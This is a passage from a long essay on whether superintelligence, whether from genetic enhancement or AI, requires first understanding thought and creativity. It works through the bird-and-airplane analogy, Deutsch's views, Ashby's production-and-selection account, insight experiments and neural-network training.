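In the 2025 discussion of *How to Make Superbabies*, a commenter used the comparison to argue against the genetic approach. The commenter doubted that people vary much in intelligence, since almost every human is far cleverer than almost any animal, and the gap between an IQ of 100 and an IQ of 160 is much smaller than the gap between a chimpanzee and a human. Similarly, eagles vary in speed, but any eagle can outfly a person. All eagles share an architecture suited to one kind of flying, and the commenter insisted that no amount of selection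 could extend it to hypersonic flight, even if breeders accepted the harms they accept in battery chickens.

One of the modellers behind GeneSmith's estimates agreed with much of this. He expected a real superintelligence to work quite differently from a human mind and to go far beyond the IQ scale, much as hypersonic aircraft surpassed eagles. But he thought people obviously differ greatly in abilities that matter to them. Someone can be stuck on a mathematics problem for days and then watch a slightly cleverer person solve it quickly. A difference that looks tiny compared with the gap between species can still determine whether anyone solves a particular problem.

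### The argument in steps

The bird comparison is easier to judge as a set of premises:

1. Selecting or editing existing variants only explores the variation within one architecture.
2. That architecture has a ceiling.
3. Superintelligence lies above the ceiling.

If all three are true, the genetic route cannot produce a superintelligent person. But it doesn't follow that somebody must understand thought before building a superintelligence. That would follow only if nobody could build a better architecture without a theory of how it works, and Ashby's own example counts against this. Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but Sadi Carnot didn't publish the first theory of the efficiency of heat engines until 1824. To improve the engine, Watt only had to find out by experiment where the older engines wasted heat.

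The first premise is nearly true by definition when it is limited to existing variants. It is false of selection in general, because natural selection turned walking dinosaurs into birds by accumulating new mutations. So the premise applies to Hsu's calculation and to GeneSmith's edits, but not to a future editor who could write entirely new DNA. Polygenic scores come from variants that people already carry, so they would give that editor no guidance about new DNA. The editor would need a theory of how genes build a brain, or a great many experiments on children.

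The second and third premises are harder to judge. They are plainly true of birds and hypersonic flight, but it matters how we know that.

### How airplanes overtook birds

A common swift can reach about 110 kilometres an hour in level flight, and a diving peregrine falcon exceeds 300. In 1967 the X-15, an American rocket plane, reached about 7,270 kilometres an hour. Hypersonic flight begins at roughly 6,000, five times the speed of sound.

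Breeders could never close this gap because the drag on a flying body rises roughly with the square of its speed, so the power needed to overcome drag rises roughly with the cube. Doubling the power of a swift's muscles would make it only about 26 per cent faster. Flying at 6,000 kilometres an hour, about 55 times its present speed, would take some 160,000 times as much power at the same altitude, and the heat of the air around the swift would kill it long before it reached that speed.

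We can be confident about the limits of bird flight because we have a theory of flight. Nobody has a comparable theory of thought from which we could work out what a human brain can never do. This is a problem for critics of the genetic route, because the less we understand thinking, the less sure we can be about the limits of the human architecture.

The Wright brothers had only part of a theory. Their 1901 glider produced about a third of the lift they had calculated. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, a wooden box with a fan, and tested up to 200 miniature wing shapes in it. They found that the standard figure for air pressure that engineers had used since the eighteenth century was about 50% too high. They also learned that long, narrow wings worked better than short, broad ones. Their next glider flew about as well as they had calculated. They used the same measurements to design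 the 1903 Flyer's propellers, which they treated as rotating wings.

People who argue about AI sometimes disagree about how much the Wrights owed to birds. One side points out that the brothers calculated that their airplane would fly, and that the calculation did not depend on any resemblance to a bird. The other side points out that Wilbur Wright had noticed birds twisting the tips of their wings to recover their balance, and that the brothers' method of controlling their airplane by warping its wings was central to their later patent disputes. Both sides are right, because watching birds helped the Wrights with control but could not have corrected the faulty figure for air pressure. They corrected that figure by measurement, without any mathematical theory of why a wing produces lift.

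They also needed a light engine. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, a character called Shorty predicts the date of powered flight solely from when engines match bird muscle in power for their weight. His opponent objects that evolution needed billions of generations to produce birds. According to the essay's data, Shorty's method would have worked. If so, nobody had to master most of the details of birds, because a better source of power made up for what they didn't know. Ashby makes a similar point about steam.

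### Where birds still do better

Airplanes beat birds at speed and at carrying heavy loads, but not at everything. AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, compared the energy efficiency of animals and flying machines by how far a unit of energy carries each kilogram of the flyer and by how far it carries the whole flyer, whatever its weight.

| Flyer | Weight × distance per unit of energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per unit of energy (m/kJ) |
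|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022–0.061 | 0.08–0.18 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 111.7 | 1,490 |

To move a kilogram a given distance, the Wright Flyer used about 50 times as much energy as an albatross. The 747-400, which entered service in 1989, still uses three or four times as much as the albatross. The only machine in the comparison that beats the albatross is the Zephyr S, a very light solar-powered drone that is about 50 times as efficient as the bird. But AI Impacts didn't count the energy that the Zephyr gains from sunlight or the help that the albatross gets from air currents. If weight is ignored, the butterfly goes roughly 200 times as far as the Zephyr on the same energy.

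AI Impacts considers these numbers weak evidence of what engineers or evolution could achieve, because the sample is small and every flyer in it also had to do other things. An albatross, for example, has to feed itself and raise chicks.

Birds can do many other things that aircraft cannot. The essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk mentions that they respond instinctively to tiny eddies in the air and grow new feathers. In a satire of such lists, Guzey calls birds the only "general flight" machines, invites the reader to watch an eagle catch a goat, and concludes that engineers are nowhere near bird-level abilities. The point is that airplanes transformed travel and war even though they cannot do everything birds can.

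Still, whether birds or airplanes come out ahead depends on the measure. In body lengths per second, a swift (about 180) is faster than the X-15 (about 130). Ordinary speed favors engineers somewhat, because birds were never under evolutionary pressure to fly faster than sound. A participant in an online debate about AI objected to comparisons like this for the same reason. He thought a fair test would compare human designs with traits that evolution had been under pressure to improve, such as the energy a bird needs to carry a given weight. Intelligence may be more like that than like speed, since cleverness presumably helped people survive during at least part of human history.

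### Is intelligence a single quantity?

*g* makes it possible to rank people by intelligence, much as flyers can be ranked by speed, but it describes differences among humans and need not apply to other kinds of mind. If a biologist tested a thousand eagles, the healthy ones would probably be better at climbing, turning and diving, so the biologist could summarise these skills in one score for flying ability. A 747 would have no sensible place on that scale, because it would far exceed every eagle in speed and range but could not land on a branch.

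The comparison has a problem because Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires an intellect to greatly exceed humans in virtually all domains of interest. An airplane doesn't exceed birds in virtually all kinds of flying, so by a similar standard it isn't a superbird. The history of flight therefore suggests that a mind built on a new architecture might far surpass people at some kinds of thinking and remain worse at others. Such a mind could be extremely important without meeting the definition.

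Vague concepts can still be good enough for a comparison. Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) made this point in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, an April Fools' Day spoof that claims to prove machines can never be larger than humans. One of its arguments is that "large" has a deeper, non-physical sense, as in "larger than life", and that no machine could be large in that sense. Another is that nobody can comprehend the processes that make humans large, so nobody will ever build a larger machine.

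A cargo ship is larger than a person, and nobody needs a theory of human growth to build one. Similarly, if some mind outdid the best people at mathematics, business, poetry and persuasion, it would be pedantic to complain that intelligence has no agreed definition. The spoof is less helpful for judging a mind that is better in some ways and worse in others, because intelligence is harder to measure than size.

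Speed of thought is the part of intelligence that best fits the comparison with flight. An edited brain would still run on neurons, so if superintelligence meant only very fast thinking, all three premises would be true and genetics could not produce it.

But speed might not be enough. Vernor Vinge, quoted in Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic, imagines a dog's mind running very fast and doubts that a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. If he is right, some differences between minds are differences in quality, and those differences would matter most for the genetic route. The comparison with flight is little help here, because nobody knows what limits the quality of thought in the way that drag limits an airplane's speed. The problems of wiring, heat and noise in a larger brain suggest that the gains will shrink at some point, but we can't tell from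 them how good the thinking could be by then.

### Chimpanzees and humans

The eagle commenter mentioned chimpanzees to show how little people differ from one another, but chimpanzees are also one of the best arguments against the commenter's conclusion. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six or seven million years ago, and the parts of the two genomes that geneticists can line up differ at only about 1.2 per cent of the letters. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's but has much the same kinds of cells in much the same arrangement. Yet only humans have mathematics and space travel. If both species count as having the same architecture, then changes within an architecture can make an enormous difference.

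Yudkowsky relies on this history in his writing about AI. In his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic, he argues that the practical effectiveness of intelligence rose sharply in human ancestors even though natural selection acted on their genes at a roughly steady rate. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, adds that the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the earlier step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. The later step should have taken far longer if each improvement had been far harder than the last. He admits in a footnote that this is "incredibly oversimplified".

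The 1.2 per cent genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees is larger than it sounds: about 35 million letters of DNA, or 3,500 times the 10,000 variants in Hsu's calculation. Most of those differences probably have no effect, and nobody knows how many matter for thinking. More importantly, nearly all humans share the variants that separate them from chimpanzees, whereas Hsu and GeneSmith want to use variants that differ between people. The step from apes to humans is therefore evidence of what changing a genome can do, but most of the changes behind it were not the kind they want to use.

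Another reply is that the change took millions of years. Six million years is 240,000 generations of 25 years each, which no breeder can match, but the change took that long mostly because natural selection worked slowly. The Illinois maize breeders raised the oil content of their high line by about 25 SDs in 100 generations, because they chose the parents each time for that one trait. Time is a more serious obstacle if the crucial changes were new mutations, since these had to arise by chance before selection could favour them.

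Culture also explains part of the gap. If Myers is right that an infant from 100,000 years ago would do fine in a modern home, then genes account for very little of the difference between a stone axe and a spacecraft. People built up the knowledge in between over thousands of generations. A child who survived alone in a forest would not invent algebra, and might look less impressive than a chimpanzee that had learned from its mother how to find food. On this view, the important genetic change was one that let people learn from each other well enough for knowledge to accumulate. A child with 500 edits would be born into a world that already had the benefit of that change.

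The cultural explanation doesn't entirely favour the critics, though. It implies that a limited change in individual brains had huge effects because of what people could then do together. Something similar might happen again if many people could follow ideas that are now too complicated for anyone. But the participant who objected to comparisons with flight also wrote that the existence of chimpanzees and humans doesn't prove that anything could surpass humans as much as humans surpass chimpanzees.

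The chimpanzee argument refutes a simple version of the eagle argument, in which genetic changes to a brain can make only a small difference to what a person or animal can do. It gives much less support to the idea that existing human genetic variants would be enough.

### A faster bird cannot design an airplane

An eagle bred to be twice as fast as any other would be no closer to inventing the jet engine, but a person more capable than anyone in history might work out how to build a better mind. This is the most important difference between the two cases, because it means the genetic route could lead to superintelligence indirectly even if all three premises are true.

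The statistician I. J. Good gave the general argument in 1965, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people in every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Enhanced people could start such a process without being superintelligent, just by finding an architecture that other researchers had missed.

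How far the process would go depends on how much a more intelligent designer helps. The philosopher David Chalmers calls the key assumption the proportionality thesis. It states that if designers become more intelligent by some amount, the systems they can design become more intelligent by the same amount. Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows only if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average. Suppose that the first improvement is worth 10 units and each later one is worth *k* times the one before. If *k* is 0.5, the total approaches 20 units. If *k* is 1, every improvement adds 10 units. If *k* is 1.1, the first twenty improvements add up to about 573 units.

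Nobody knows the value of *k* for minds. In one scenario Yudkowsky describes, the "intelligence fizzle", engineers build minds as able as von Neumann's, but the easy discoveries are gone, and millions of such minds accomplish only a little more than one would. Genetic enhancement is also disappointing in that scenario.

The history of flight only modestly supports the hope that more capable people would bring success. The Wright brothers were bicycle makers who had not been to college, and they got ahead of better-known rivals largely by measuring carefully. In an online debate about AI, one participant doubted that people who thought twice as fast would develop technology twice as fast, since building and testing take most of the time. Another compared the hope of a rapid breakthrough to expecting a Babylonian mathematician, running on a supercomputer, to discover modern physics. The mathematician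 might be very capable but still lack the ideas and instruments developed in the centuries since.

These are good reasons to expect less than an explosion, but ability still matters. Even among the gifted children in the study that Hsu cites, the highest scorers were far more likely than the lowest to earn patents and doctorates. Understanding thought may also be a different kind of problem from building an airplane. The Wrights could see within seconds whether a wing worked, whereas someone with a theory of creativity may not know what to measure. If the missing step is an idea that very few people could have, a few more people of von Neumann's ability could matter a great deal, even if none of them was superintelligent.

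## Must creativity and insight be understood before they can be surpassed?

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a program that could think about anything a person can. In "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay in the magazine Aeon, the Oxford physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argued that its builders would first have to understand how people create new ideas. He thinks nobody could build an AGI the way James Watt improved the steam engine, half a century before anyone had a theory of heat engines.

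Deutsch wrote that hoping to build an AGI before anyone knows in detail how one would work is "like expecting skyscrapers to learn to fly if we build them tall enough". A blog post, *Aeon Magazine: "Creative blocks"* (2014), quotes this sentence from the full essay, but the abridged version from the Oxford Martin School (2012) omits it.

Deutsch thinks that improving chess programs brings them no closer to thinking, just as making a building taller brings it no closer to flying, because height produces no lift. But the comparison assumes what he has to prove, which is that more of the same can't supply the missing ability. Some people hope that it can. Snowflakes and whirlpools arise from water molecules that follow simple rules, and thought might similarly arise from a large enough network of artificial neurons. *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior*, an essay by the computer designer Danny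 Hillis, calls this "a seductive idea", because nobody would have to understand intelligence first.

### Guesses and criticism

Deutsch thinks that people differ from everything else we know of because they create explanations. They know why there are infinitely many prime numbers, and that apples fall because space-time is curved. They could not have got the idea of curved space-time just by watching apples fall, however many they watched. Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people guess at explanations and then look for faults in them, a process he called conjecture and criticism.

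Deutsch uses the calendar as a counterexample to the rival view that people learn by induction, which means extending patterns in their experience. For years, every date he saw began with "19", until one day they began with "20". He expected the change because he knew how people count years, but a machine that only extended the pattern would have predicted another "19".

A reader in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a forum discussion of the essay, thought this was unfair to induction. A program that had seen every year from 1900 to 1999 in order could detect that 0 always follows 9 and that the digit to the left then goes up by one, which makes 2000 a plausible next year. The reader admitted that the data also fit a pattern in which the third digit starts again at 0 and 1900 comes next. More data would help, but the program would still need a way to propose patterns and choose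 between them.

Deutsch also argues that nobody can specify creativity the way programmers specify other tasks. A programmer can check a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit against a list of correct answers prepared in advance. But nobody can list acceptable new explanations of dark matter, the unseen mass that seems to hold galaxies together, because anyone who could would already have those explanations.

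This doesn't follow, because a test need not contain the answers. Someone can check whether a key opens a lock without knowing beforehand what shape the key must be. Another comment in the discussion made this point about dark matter: a program could generate hypotheses at random and compare each with the astronomical data. But fitting the data is a weak test. The hypothesis that invisible angels push every galaxy exactly as needed would pass it. A program that creates explanations needs some way to reject bad ones like this and to find better ones in a feasible amount of time.

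Deutsch concludes that building an AGI is a problem for philosophy, not computer science or neurophysiology. Popper's theory alone wouldn't solve it, he says, but without that theory nobody can say what the program must do. He still thinks it plausible that "just a single idea stands between us and the breakthrough". Humans can create explanations and apes can't, he argues, so the information needed to do this must lie in the few differences between their DNA.

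Those differences are few only compared with a whole genome. Each letter of DNA holds two bits, so the 35 million letters that differ between humans and chimpanzees hold almost 9 megabytes, roughly as much as eight long novels. Most of them probably do nothing, but the rest could easily encode more than one idea. A commenter in the forum discussion found a more basic flaw. If intelligence needs four abilities and chimpanzees already have three, someone who builds a machine still has to supply all four. No machine at the time could do everything a chimpanzee can.

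### A search with no fixed objective

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), a chapter of the collection *Possible Minds*, Deutsch explains more fully why he thinks creativity differs from what programs do. A chess program has one unchanging goal. Deutsch says every improvement since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from narrowing the program's search to the moves most likely to reach that goal. A person can also choose the most interesting move over the winning one, or give up chess and invent a new game.

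Deutsch accepts that thinking is a search through a space of ideas too large to explore completely. But goals are ideas too, and the search can change them. A physicist in 1900 might have set out to measure the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light, and ended up asking whether it existed. A program whose goal was to measure the ether more accurately would have scored that question as a failure.

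He therefore expects that AGI researchers will have to stop setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it. He compares that method to a school that makes disobedience a compulsory subject, with an exam at the end of term and extra credit for pupils who don't turn up. He also rejects Bayesian updating as an account of thinking. This is the standard mathematical rule for adjusting the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in, and it can be used to choose among existing guesses but not to make a new one.

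The origin of human minds is hard to reconcile with this argument. Natural selection favored only traits that helped our ancestors leave descendants, yet it produced people who choose celibacy or study prime numbers. A process with a fixed criterion and no understanding therefore produced minds that choose their own goals. Deutsch himself calls human evolution the only known case of thought starting. He asks whether researchers could repeat it with ape-like programs in a virtual world, and objects mainly that the experiment would be immoral because it would probably cause vast suffering. He adds that the resulting minds might get stuck in an unchanging culture, as he thinks prehistoric people did for hundreds of thousands of years. These objections are serious, but they don't show that a theory must come first.

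### Can there be a higher kind of mind?

Deutsch has an argument that leaves little room for Bostrom's quality superintelligence, whether it comes from a laboratory dish or a data centre.

A computer is universal if it can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. A cheap phone is universal, and so were many of the room-sized machines of the 1950s. Deutsch argues that the human brain is universal too. If all thinking is computation, a human can in principle think anything that any other mind can, and falls short only in speed and memory. Technology can make up for both, because people can use whatever hardware the other mind runs on.

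Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch to defend this in the podcast interview *David Deutsch*. Deutsch brought up the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that some truths may be beyond us, just as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. On this view, other beings might have special hardware for such concepts. Deutsch answered that any special part of a brain works by sending signals and changing the levels of chemicals. An artificial device could compute which signals to send, he said, so a person who lacked the part could have it added.

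His argument contradicts both sides of the comparison between birds and airplanes. If he is right, neither breeding cleverer people nor designing a new architecture would produce a higher kind of mind, because the step from apes to people was the last of its kind, and the 747 has no counterpart among minds.

However, universality implies very little about performance. Someone who carried out one step per second with pencil and paper would need about 32,000 years to do what a computer running a trillion steps per second does in one second. Deutsch would let this person use the computer, but running a program doesn't require understanding it. A clerk could follow every instruction of a proof-checking program without knowing what any of the proofs are about.

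Bostrom's definition also concerns how well a mind performs. Deutsch concedes in the abridged "Creative Blocks" that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people. If universal minds can already differ that much, universality can't rule out a mind thousands of times as productive as the most productive human. It rules out only a mind whose ideas no human could ever understand, however much time and help they had.

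Even that conclusion requires creativity to be all or nothing. Patel doubted this, and described a cat that works out, without being shown by another cat, how to open a door by jumping on the handle. This looks like a conjecture followed by a test. If cats have a limited form of creativity, humans may have a less limited form, and there may be forms less limited than ours. Deutsch replied that the cat is running a very sophisticated program from its genes, that the same program would lead the next cat to do the same thing in the same circumstances, and that no cat can tell a story. He may be right, but nobody can point to the feature of a human brain that makes the difference, so the claim that creativity has no degrees is also a conjecture.

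### How Deutsch explains IQ

If all healthy people have universal minds, it is puzzling that they differ so much in what they manage to understand. Patel put this problem to Deutsch, citing a literacy survey in which between 21 and 24 per cent of American adults scored at the lowest level and could not, for example, find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether these people could explain quantum computing.

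Deutsch said they could. He distinguishes the brain's hardware from its software, the ideas and habits a person has acquired, and thinks that only people with brain damage have hardware too poor for such things. He argued that a quarter of the population is far too many to have brain damage, so the cause must be software. He compared them to his friend Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Someone who grew up with different concepts would have to learn a whole culture before learning physics. He described IQ as the ability to function at a high level in our civilisation's intellectual culture.

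The inference from "a quarter of the population" to "software" is weak. A quarter of American men are shorter than about five feet seven inches, and nothing is wrong with their bodies. Thousands of small genetic differences could make brains vary in the same way. On a bell curve, about 24 per cent of people would then have an IQ below 89 without any defect.

Patel's best evidence was that identical twins raised in different families have IQs with a correlation he gave as 0.8, about as high as the correlation between the same people's scores on two different days. The best-known study of such twins, led by Thomas Bouchard in Minnesota, found correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 in fewer than 50 pairs. Deutsch answered that correlations are everywhere and that researchers can't control for everything. He suggested that IQ might depend on how well adults treat a child between the ages of three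 and a half and four and a half. Adults might unknowingly respond to some feature of the child's appearance that identical twins share.

Nobody can rule this out from the twin evidence alone, but it is a poor explanation by Deutsch's own standards. In his books he says a good explanation is hard to vary, but an unknown feature that causes an unknown kind of treatment could explain almost any result. Patel also mentioned a correlation of about 0.3 between skull size and IQ, which a theory about treatment would have to explain separately.

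The dispute also matters less for embryo selection than it first appears. If Deutsch is right and certain variants give a child a face that makes adults explain things more patiently, an embryo with those variants would still be likely to grow into a person with a higher IQ, and a clinic would still gain by choosing it. Deutsch agrees that software can be partly genetic and denies only that this makes it unchangeable. But his theory would make a big difference at the extremes. Ten thousand variants that each made adults a little more patient with a child could not produce a more capable mind than ordinary teaching could, and once researchers identified how adults treated such children, parents could treat every child that way.

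### Creativity as production and selection

Other thinkers consider creativity less mysterious than Deutsch does. W. Ross Ashby wrote in the 1956 paper reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* that geniuses are distinguished by their skill in throwing away bad ideas, and that we are wrong to admire them for producing new ones. New ideas are easy to produce, since a kaleidoscope, a sheep's entrails or a noisy vacuum tube can supply any number of them.

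Ashby illustrated this with an equation of 13 symbols. If each symbol can be any of 50 letters and signs, there are 50^13 possible strings, or about 2^73, so a sequence of 73 yes-or-no choices can pick out any one of them. Gas molecules constantly produce such sequences by turning left or right after each collision. Ashby calculated that the molecules in one cubic centimetre of air produce the equation's sequence more than a hundred thousand times a second. A child who doodles symbols will also write the equation sooner or later, along with much nonsense. As the child learns mathematics, the nonsense stops, and the child becomes less productive and more selective.

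Ashby then had to explain how a machine could select better than its designer. He imagined wanting a plumber and knowing of two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a one-bit selection between two possibilities. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits, since 2^15.6 is about 50,000. The small selection has led to a much larger one. Similarly, a gardener chooses only the sieve, which then separates out the stones.

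Ashby had already built a simple machine on this principle, the Homeostat. It had four connected boxes, each with a needle that was supposed to stay in the centre. When someone disturbed the connections, the machine tried new settings from a table of random numbers until all four needles settled again. He had supplied about 300,000 combinations without working out which would succeed.

The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar theory of human creativity in 1960, under the name "blind variation and selective retention". The process needs a source of variations, a consistent way of selecting among them, and a way of keeping those selected. Natural selection does this through mutation, survival and inheritance, while a thinker does it by trying out ideas mentally, rejecting most and remembering the rest.

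Campbell used "blind" to mean that the thinker can't know beforehand which new idea will succeed, not that every idea is equally likely. An experienced chemist doesn't try substances at random, but her experience can guide her only as far as what chemists have already found out. Campbell argued that beyond that she has to guess, and that her experience also came originally from earlier guesses that succeeded. His theory is close to Popper's conjecture and criticism, and Popper later praised it.

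### Where the candidates and the test come from

Ashby knew that blind search is hopelessly slow for most problems. If a solution has 1,000 parts with 100 possible settings each, there are 100^1000 combinations, and a machine that tested a million per microsecond would need about 10^1,981 years. If the machine could test each part separately, it would need only 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day at one per second. A burglar has the same advantage when each dial of a lock clicks at the right number.

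But the burglar has to know that the dials click. Ashby listed other ways to shorten a search, such as experimenting on a model, sampling possibilities that vary smoothly, and using solutions to similar problems. All of them use knowledge about the problem. He expected scientists to have some of this knowledge in nearly every case after two centuries of research, which is reasonable for the economic planning he had in mind. Creativity matters most where this knowledge is missing or misleading.

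The mathematics of induction has the same gap. Readers in the forum discussion objected that Deutsch ignored Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that treats every possible hypothesis as a computer program. It rejects programs that contradict the data and halves the weight of the rest for each extra bit of length. This defines the whole space of candidates and a way to rank them, without any theory of human creativity. But there are about 10^301 possible 1,000-bit programs, and as one participant put it, physicists can't just test every possible program to see which ones explain dark matter.

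Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a blog post on Deutsch's essay, makes a similar objection to Popper. There may be infinitely many hypotheses for any set of facts, and Popper's method gives no way to choose which to consider. The post proposes that people simply recognise the promising ones, and that no program could do the same. It argues that applying a rule requires first recognising what the rule applies to, so if recognition also followed rules, each act of recognition would require an earlier one, without end. A reader replied that the chain can end in something simple and hardwired. That seems right, because a thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold without first recognising anything. So the post doesn't show that recognition is beyond computers, but it is correct that Popper left recognition unexplained.

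Somebody also has to supply the test. The designer of Ashby's economic machine specifies fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and at least £500 a year for every family. The machine may find an arrangement that no economist would have thought of, but it can't assess whether these are the right goals. Deutsch would say that this leaves out creativity altogether. A weaker conclusion is that creative thinking does have the general form of production and selection, but anyone who wants to build a creative mind still has to find out how people narrow the possibilities and judge what remains.

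### What experiments on insight have found

Psychologists have studied creative thought mostly through insight, in which a solution comes suddenly after a period of being stuck. In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The solution that interested him was to tie a weight, such as a pair of pliers, to one cord and set it swinging. About 39 per cent of his participants thought of this unaided.

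When others were stuck, Maier walked past and brushed against a cord as if by accident, making it swing. Many then found the solution, typically within 45 seconds. When he asked them afterwards how the idea had come to them, most didn't mention the swinging cord. Even when he pressed them, fewer than a third did. One psychology professor said he had pictured monkeys swinging through trees. People can evidently have a new idea without knowing where it came from, so asking creative people about their methods may reveal very little.

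In 1987, Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe tested whether people can feel an insight approaching. Every 15 seconds, participants rated how close they felt to a solution. The ratings rose steadily on algebra problems but stayed low on insight problems until just before the answer. This shows that people couldn't report progress toward an insight, though they may still have been making some.

In a 2004 study of insight, Mark Jung-Beeman and colleagues gave people three words, such as *pine*, *crab* and *sauce*, and asked for a fourth that goes with all of them (*apple*). Electrodes over the right temple recorded a burst of rapid brain activity about 0.3 seconds before participants pressed a button to report a solution that came by insight. The burst was weaker for solutions they reached step by step. In a 2016 study of such puzzles by Carola Salvi and colleagues, 94 per cent of the answers that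 came by insight were correct, against 78 per cent of the others.

In 2025, Maxi Becker, Tobias Sommer and Roberto Cabeza scanned people's brains as they tried to recognise objects in high-contrast black-and-white pictures. When recognition came with a strong "aha!", activity patterns in visual areas changed more, and the hippocampus, which helps to form memories, was more active. Participants also remembered those solutions better five days later. Cabeza said that an "aha!" moment almost doubles memory.

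These results don't show where in the brain creativity occurs. In 2010, Arne Dietrich and Riam Kanso reviewed 72 brain experiments on creativity and insight and found that creative thinking didn't depend on any single region or mental process. The laboratory puzzles are also much easier than science. In the word puzzle, for example, the possible answers and the test for them are already supplied. A program could check each of 50,000 dictionary words against the three clues, making 150,000 checks in less than a second.

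The closest thing to a theory of insight that can be run as a program comes from the nine-dot puzzle. The task is to join nine dots, arranged in a three-by-three square, with four straight lines without lifting the pen. The solution requires lines that extend beyond the square, and hardly anyone finds it. Even when Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba told people in 1981 that they had to go outside the square, only about one in five succeeded, because they still had to work out which lines to try.

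In 2001 James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle explained the difficulty with a model precise enough to run. They assumed that people judge each line by whether it covers its share of the remaining dots. With nine dots and four lines, the first line needs to cover at least 2.25 dots, and a line along one side covers three. The second and third lines each need to cover two, and do. The fourth falls short because it can reach only one of the last two dots. People therefore see no reason to leave the square until the attempt is almost over.

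This is a good explanation of why people get stuck, but the psychologists chose the puzzle, described the possible lines and supplied the rule for measuring progress. Someone would have to do all of that again before the model could work on another problem, such as dark matter. The brain recordings don't fill this gap, because a burst of activity 0.3 seconds before an answer doesn't show how the brain found the word *apple*.

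### Many parts and no single secret

Yudkowsky disagrees with Deutsch about what kind of understanding is missing. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he argues that intelligence has no single essence to discover. He describes the mind as a system of specialised parts that depend on one another, much as an animal needs its heart to catch prey, though the heart can't catch anything by itself. Anatomists divide each side of the cortex into 52 areas. Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers failed for decades because they kept looking for a single principle behind intelligence, a habit he calls "physics envy".

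He also argues from evolution that the machinery of thought lies mostly in genes that everyone shares. Suppose that an eye needs five independent genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and that only 20 per cent of people have each one. Then only one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye. Selection can't build or keep complicated machinery that comes together this rarely, so everyone must have almost all of it. He calls the variants that make one person cleverer than another a "surface froth" on this shared design, and advises AI researchers to study the shared design.

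This supports the claim that existing variants only tune a common architecture. It doesn't show that tuning has small effects, since a slightly better lens can determine whether someone can read a page. The idea that the mind has many parts also fits the genetic evidence rather well. Small changes could help or harm such a mind in many places, and geneticists have found thousands of small effects.

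If Yudkowsky is right, understanding will probably come in pieces over a long time, and no single idea will complete it. But his argument doesn't establish that a builder must understand every piece. He himself emphasises that evolution produced all of them without understanding any. Evolution was slow, though, and could only add parts that were immediately useful. Deutsch has kept to his view as AI systems have begun to produce creative work. The Decoder reports him as saying that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations.

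### Copying what nobody understands

Like Deutsch, Benson-Tilsen starts from our ignorance of how human thinking works, but he draws a different practical conclusion. He remarks that human thinking is neither visible nor understood in a passage of *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* about better methods of thought, such as mathematical proof or the habit of noticing one's own rationalisations. Programmers can share a faulty program, reproduce the fault and repair it, but people can't do this with a faulty way of thinking because nobody can inspect the steps.

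He finds similar obstacles in other methods that require people to work out for themselves how to improve a mind. A computer connected to the brain, for example, would need code that does something useful with the brain's signals, and nobody knows how to write it. The genetic route attracts him in large part because polygenic scores avoid these problems. He writes that editing or selecting genomes before birth "is the way that will work."

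That confidence seems excessive while nobody can reliably restore a cultured cell's epigenetic state. But his plan doesn't need a theory of creativity, because parents have always produced creative people without one. It might need one if the human design turned out to have a limit not far above von Neumann, because polygenic scores can't guide a new design.

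## Do trained AI systems show that such understanding is unnecessary?

The genetic route copies a design that nobody understands, while Deutsch wants engineers to understand creativity before they build a mind. Most AI developers take neither approach. They specify an architecture, an objective and a training process, and training produces procedures that they didn't write and mostly can't state. In November 2026, a mathematician working with an AI system built this way produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, until then the most famous open problem in mathematics. If the system's contribution was creative, its developers built a creative system without a theory of creativity.

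### How training finds a procedure

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The smallest possible network multiplies its input by one weight, *w*. Suppose its designer wants it to turn 3 into 9 and starts with *w* = 2, so the output is 6. The error is 3, and the usual penalty is its square, 9. Here the penalty falls at a rate of 18 per unit increase in *w*. Training raises *w* by a small fraction of this slope, say a hundredth, to 2.18. The output becomes 6.54 and the penalty drops to about 6. After many such steps *w* settles at 3. The designer supplied an example and a penalty, but not the rule "multiply by three".

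Anyone can read that rule off a single weight, but large language models have billions. Developers first train them to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Someone who can follow a proof will predict its last line better than someone who can't. The same is presumably true of a network, so training favours weights that do something like following the proof. Developers then train the model on problems with checkable answers. If it makes 16 attempts at a problem and a checker accepts two, training makes the steps in those two more likely in future. This is Ashby's production and selection, except that the guesses become less random as training continues.

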